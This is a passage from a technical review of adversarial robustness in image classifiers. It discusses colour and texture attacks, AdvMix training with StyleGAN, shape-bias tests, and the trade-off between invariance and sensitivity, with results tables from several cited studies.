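The ReColorAdv-trained colour network leads the grayscale one by 2.9 points on clean images, compared with 3.9 points after ordinary training, which suggests it keeps about three quarters of the benefit of colour. It also leads by 6.9 points under attack, even though the attacker can change the colour of its input images as well as their lightness. The network has most likely learned to tolerate small colour shifts rather than ignore colour, because ReColorAdv's budget is too small to turn a blue sky green.

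The comparison is indirect because each row describes a single network and colour may have helped during training in other ways. A more direct test would show grayscale pictures to the ReColorAdv-trained colour network. If the network ignores colour, its accuracy should hardly change, although a drop could also occur because grayscale pictures differ from the ones it was trained on.

The ordinary grayscale network's 4.1% also shows that ignoring hue would not be enough to resist ReColorAdv, which changes lightness too.

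Converting images to grayscale helps when the attacker has not planned for it. Zhao and colleagues made colour-curve images that fooled an Inception-v3 network 88.7% of the time, and converting them to grayscale cut this to 30.9%. The conversion alone changes some of the network's answers, so the attack did not cause all of the remaining errors. A pixel attack still succeeded 83.8% of the time after conversion. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked the grayscale network directly, so their search could concentrate on lightness.

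### Loss curves and feature maps

The flat loss curves of Hsiung and colleagues' composite-trained network show that shifting all the hues in a picture by the same amount hardly affects its answers on the pictures they selected. The hue attack's low success rate on CIFAR-10 is broader evidence of this. But neither result shows whether the network ignores hue, because a network that compares hues within a picture would also have a flat curve.

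Composite training may also discourage the model from using relative hue. The published formula clips hues at 360°. If the code does the same, a shift of 50° turns hues of 300° and 340° into 350° and 360°, which shrinks the difference between them from 40° to 10°. Large shifts would turn many different colours into the same red.

The evidence on colour curves is also indirect. Zhao and colleagues' curve-trained network has smoother feature maps (records of where each filter responds in a picture), which suggests that it relies less on texture but is weak evidence about its use of colour. Comparing a picture's maps with those of a recoloured copy would be more informative.

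The network's lower accuracy under curves steeper than those in training is more useful evidence, because it suggests the network tolerates only a limited range of colour changes. Some of the loss could also come from weaker contrast. A curve that is steep in one place must be flatter elsewhere, and the flatter parts reduce the contrast between similar shades. This can hide edges, which would lower the accuracy of even a network that ignored colour.

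Zimmerli and colleagues' networks, fine-tuned on coloured polygon patterns, are a clearer case of limited tolerance. With patterns at about half opacity, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, a fine-tuned network 87.2% and people 93.3%. But patterns in new colours did more damage to the fine-tuned networks than patterns in familiar colours, which would not happen if the networks had learned to ignore the overlay's colour.

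### AdvMix and coloured digits

AdvMix trains a network to ignore properties that its designer has declared irrelevant. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, split a generator's code into a part a, which may affect the label, and a part b, which should not. Training minimises the loss under the worst choice of b:

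$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,y)}\left[\max_{b\in B} L\big(F(G(a,b)),\,y\big)\right]$$

G is the generator, F is the classifier with weights θ, y is the correct label, and B is the set of allowed values for b. For handwritten digits, a would hold the shape and b the colour. If a red 3 is easy for the classifier and a blue 3 is hard, the classifier trains on the blue 3, still labelled "3".

The method uses StyleGAN, whose later layers mostly control fine properties such as colour. It has three steps:

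1. Find a code that reproduces each training picture. The search compares pixels and VGG features, and an extra term favours codes that still give a similar picture after a change of fine style.
2. Keep the coarse part of the code and replace the fine part with one from a randomly generated picture. Then adjust the fine part by gradient steps to raise the loss, moving each number by less than 0.03.
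3. Repeat from up to five random starting points, and train on a version that the classifier gets wrong if the search finds one.

Gowal and colleagues compared this with random mixing, which replaces the fine part without looking for a harmful choice.

The first experiment used coloured digits. In the training set, each digit had its own typical colour, so a network could classify the digits by colour without learning any shapes. In the test set, the colours were random. Ordinary training did worse when the training colours varied less around their typical values. Both kinds of mixing beat the other methods at every level of variation.

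They then trained StyleGAN on unbalanced data, so that it rarely produced some colours. The next table gives percentage accuracy on randomly coloured test digits. The linear classifier's digits were only red, green or blue.

| Classifier | StyleGAN's training data | Random mixing | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | Balanced | 99.11 | 99.19 |
| Five-layer network | Mostly zeros and ones | 98.87 | 99.07 |
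| Five-layer network | Mostly zeros | 97.63 | 98.79 |
| Linear | Balanced | 88.55 | 85.07 |
| Linear | 99% red | 83.18 | 85.02 |
| Linear | 99.9% red | 53.56 | 85.00 |

Random mixing is enough when the generator produces all colours equally often. For the linear classifier, it is then 3.5 points better than AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can be unstable. With a generator trained on 99.9% red digits, random mixing falls to 53.56% while AdvMix stays at 85.00%. Searching for harmful changes is therefore most useful when they are rare.

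It is less clear how AdvMix finds the green and blue digits. If StyleGAN makes one digit in a thousand green or blue, only about 0.5% of pictures would have a green or blue digit among their five random starting points. Either the gradient steps can turn red digits into other colours, or a few hundred green and blue examples are enough for a linear classifier.

The results on these digits are the best evidence that training can make a network discard a colour cue. A linear classifier can ignore colour by giving equal weights to a pixel's red, green and blue values. A red stroke and a green stroke of the same strength then add the same amount to the score, and only the position of the ink matters. The classifier still uses the contrast between the digit and its black background, which recolouring does not remove.

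*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports similar evidence. When the colours of digits' backgrounds changed between training and testing, ordinary classifiers became less accurate on the test digits as training went on, apparently because they had learned to rely on the background. Classifiers trained with a known model of the colour change scored above 99%.

### AdvMix on photographs of faces

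Gowal and colleagues also trained classifiers for four facial attributes in CelebA, of which they named only smiling. They treated StyleGAN's styles at resolutions from 128 to 1,024 pixels as irrelevant to the label. The table gives accuracy on unmodified test photographs.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49 | 90.22 | 83.52 | 78.05 |
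| Pixel noise, budget 8 | 95.22 | 89.29 | 79.46 | 74.39 |
| Random mixing | 96.70 | 90.36 | 84.49 | 76.41 |
| AdvMix | 97.56 | 92.29 | 85.65 | 79.47 |

AdvMix raises accuracy on smiling from 90.22% to 92.29%, removing about a fifth of the errors. It also has the highest accuracy on the other three attributes. Random mixing helps less and lowers accuracy on the fourth attribute.

The gains suggest that these tasks did not require the fine style, or that ordinary networks relied on it too much. The gains do not show that the AdvMix network ignores it, because the test photographs had their original styles. Which properties are irrelevant also depends on the task. Make-up and skin tone should not affect a classifier's judgement of whether a person is smiling, but the same training would teach a hair-colour classifier to make mistakes.

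### Shape and texture tests

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test of whether a network relies on shape or texture. Its cue-conflict pictures combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a keyboard with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the percentage that match the shape. A network that gives the shape's class for 30 pictures, the texture's class for 70 and something else for the rest has a shape bias of 30%.

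*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve ResNet-50s trained on pixel noise. On the cue-conflict test, training with an L-infinity budget of 8 raised shape bias from 22% to 74%. A reader might conclude that these networks had almost stopped using texture.

But shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without the network recognising shapes any better. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test that shows each cue in a separate picture. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the rank the network gives the correct class, so a correct class ranked second scores 1/2. The table gives the average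 scores.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| L-infinity, budget 0.5 | 41% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| L-infinity, budget 2 | 58% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| L-infinity, budget 8 | 74% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| L2, budget 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Adversarial training with the largest L-infinity budget lowers the texture score only from 0.57 to 0.50, and it lowers the shape score too. The network becomes slightly worse at using both cues but does not discard texture. Training on randomly restyled pictures makes the network much better at recognising shape, and it lowers texture recognition by about as much as adversarial training does.

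The new test's results are inconclusive. Kim and colleagues assumed that pixel training should not change the balance between shape and texture, so they took the lack of a significant change (p = 0.489) as a sign that their test works. When they used more ambiguous classes, the change became significant (p = 0.006). They also applied two other recent tests to the same networks, and only one showed a significant change.

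There are good reasons to distrust the cue-conflict test, though. In Kim and colleagues' user study, people identified only 42% of its textures, but 87% of those in the new test. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that removing the texture outside the object raised one ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%, and that also changing the object's size raised it to as much as 89.1%. The network was the same, so much of the measured bias depended on how the pictures were made.

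In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a network keeps when one cue is mostly removed. They smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture, shuffled a 6-by-6 grid of patches to break up local shape, and converted pictures to grayscale to remove colour. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture weakened, 92% with colour removed and 28% with local shape broken up. People kept 98%, almost 100% and 76% respectively. Smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates artificial edges, so these figures only approximate reliance on each cue.

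*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) also tests shape and texture in separate pictures. Such tests would suit networks trained on colour and texture attacks, because they can show whether a network has lost the ability to use one cue or gained the ability to use another.

Training on a texture attack should push a network towards shape, because the attacked picture keeps its original label. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on conflicting pictures, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. The networks learned to rely on shape when the label was "chimpanzee" and on texture when it was "lemon". Xu and colleagues did not run a shape-bias test on their texture-trained network.

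Relying more on shape does not make a network ignore colour. Kihara and colleagues (2026) ran their hue-rotation test on nine networks. The one trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a strong shape bias but was about as sensitive to hue as the ordinary network. An adversarially trained network lost the most accuracy. They suggest that this network had become less able to use fine texture and so relied more on colour. If so, training against an attack on one cue can make a network more vulnerable to attacks on another.

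### When ignoring a cue is an error

Sometimes the attacked cue determines the object's class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as a picture changed so that people would give it a new class but the classifier's answer stays the same. In ordinary adversarial examples, by contrast, the answer changes when it should not.

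They argue that a single budget cannot prevent both errors unless the measure of distance agrees with human judgement. The same argument applies to hue. Suppose a lemon has a hue of 55° and a lime of the same shape has a hue of 90°. A hue budget of 20° is too small to turn the lemon's hue into the lime's, but it doesn't protect against a 60° shift in the hue of a red car. A budget of 60° covers that shift, but it also trains the network to call a green fruit "lemon".

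*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with digits. A classifier that first turns every pixel black or white resists most small pixel changes. But the conversion can also erase a faint stroke that makes people read a one as a four, so the classifier still labels the digit a one. A grayscale classifier has the same weakness with colour, because it can't distinguish two fruits that differ only in hue.

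Tramèr and colleagues tested robust MNIST classifiers on digits that they had changed just enough to alter the class. With changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, people agreed on a new class for 21 of 100 digits. An undefended network gave the new class for 33% of these, while a network trained on L-infinity noise with the same limit gave it for none. The sample is small, but the pattern held for other defences and other kinds of change.

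One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The guarantee was valid, but the classifier kept the original label for many digits that people now read differently.

Standard test sets can hide this problem because they seldom contain classes that differ mainly in the attacked cue. CIFAR-10 has no lemons and limes, for example, so a network could score well on it after losing the ability to tell hues apart. Burgert and colleagues found much greater reliance on colour in most of the medical datasets they tested, and greater reliance on texture and colour in aerial and satellite photographs. Training on full-wheel hue shifts would be riskier for a classifier of blood cells or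 skin lesions than for one of cars.

### Protecting informative cues

A designer can try to preserve a useful cue by leaving it out of the attack. Composite training partly does this by limiting changes in saturation, though not in hue. Watanabe and colleagues protected their robot's colour-dependent tasks by leaving hue out of the random changes. AdvMix lets the designer choose which parts of the code may change. A designer could also set a different budget for each class, such as a narrow range of hues for lemons and a wide one for cars. Hsiung and colleagues used the same hue budget for every class.

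These remedies depend on knowing in advance which changes matter. Gowal and colleagues accept that designers often don't know this, and that a generator rarely separates relevant from irrelevant properties cleanly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task. A budget can therefore protect the cues a designer thinks of, but not every cue.

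Adding harmless changes to the training also helped only partly. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on small rotations and shifts as well as pixel noise, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large noise budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

The studies of hue shifts, ReColorAdv and colour curves do not report an equivalent test for colour. Such a test would involve recolouring lemons until people call them limes, then checking whether the trained network changes its answer too.
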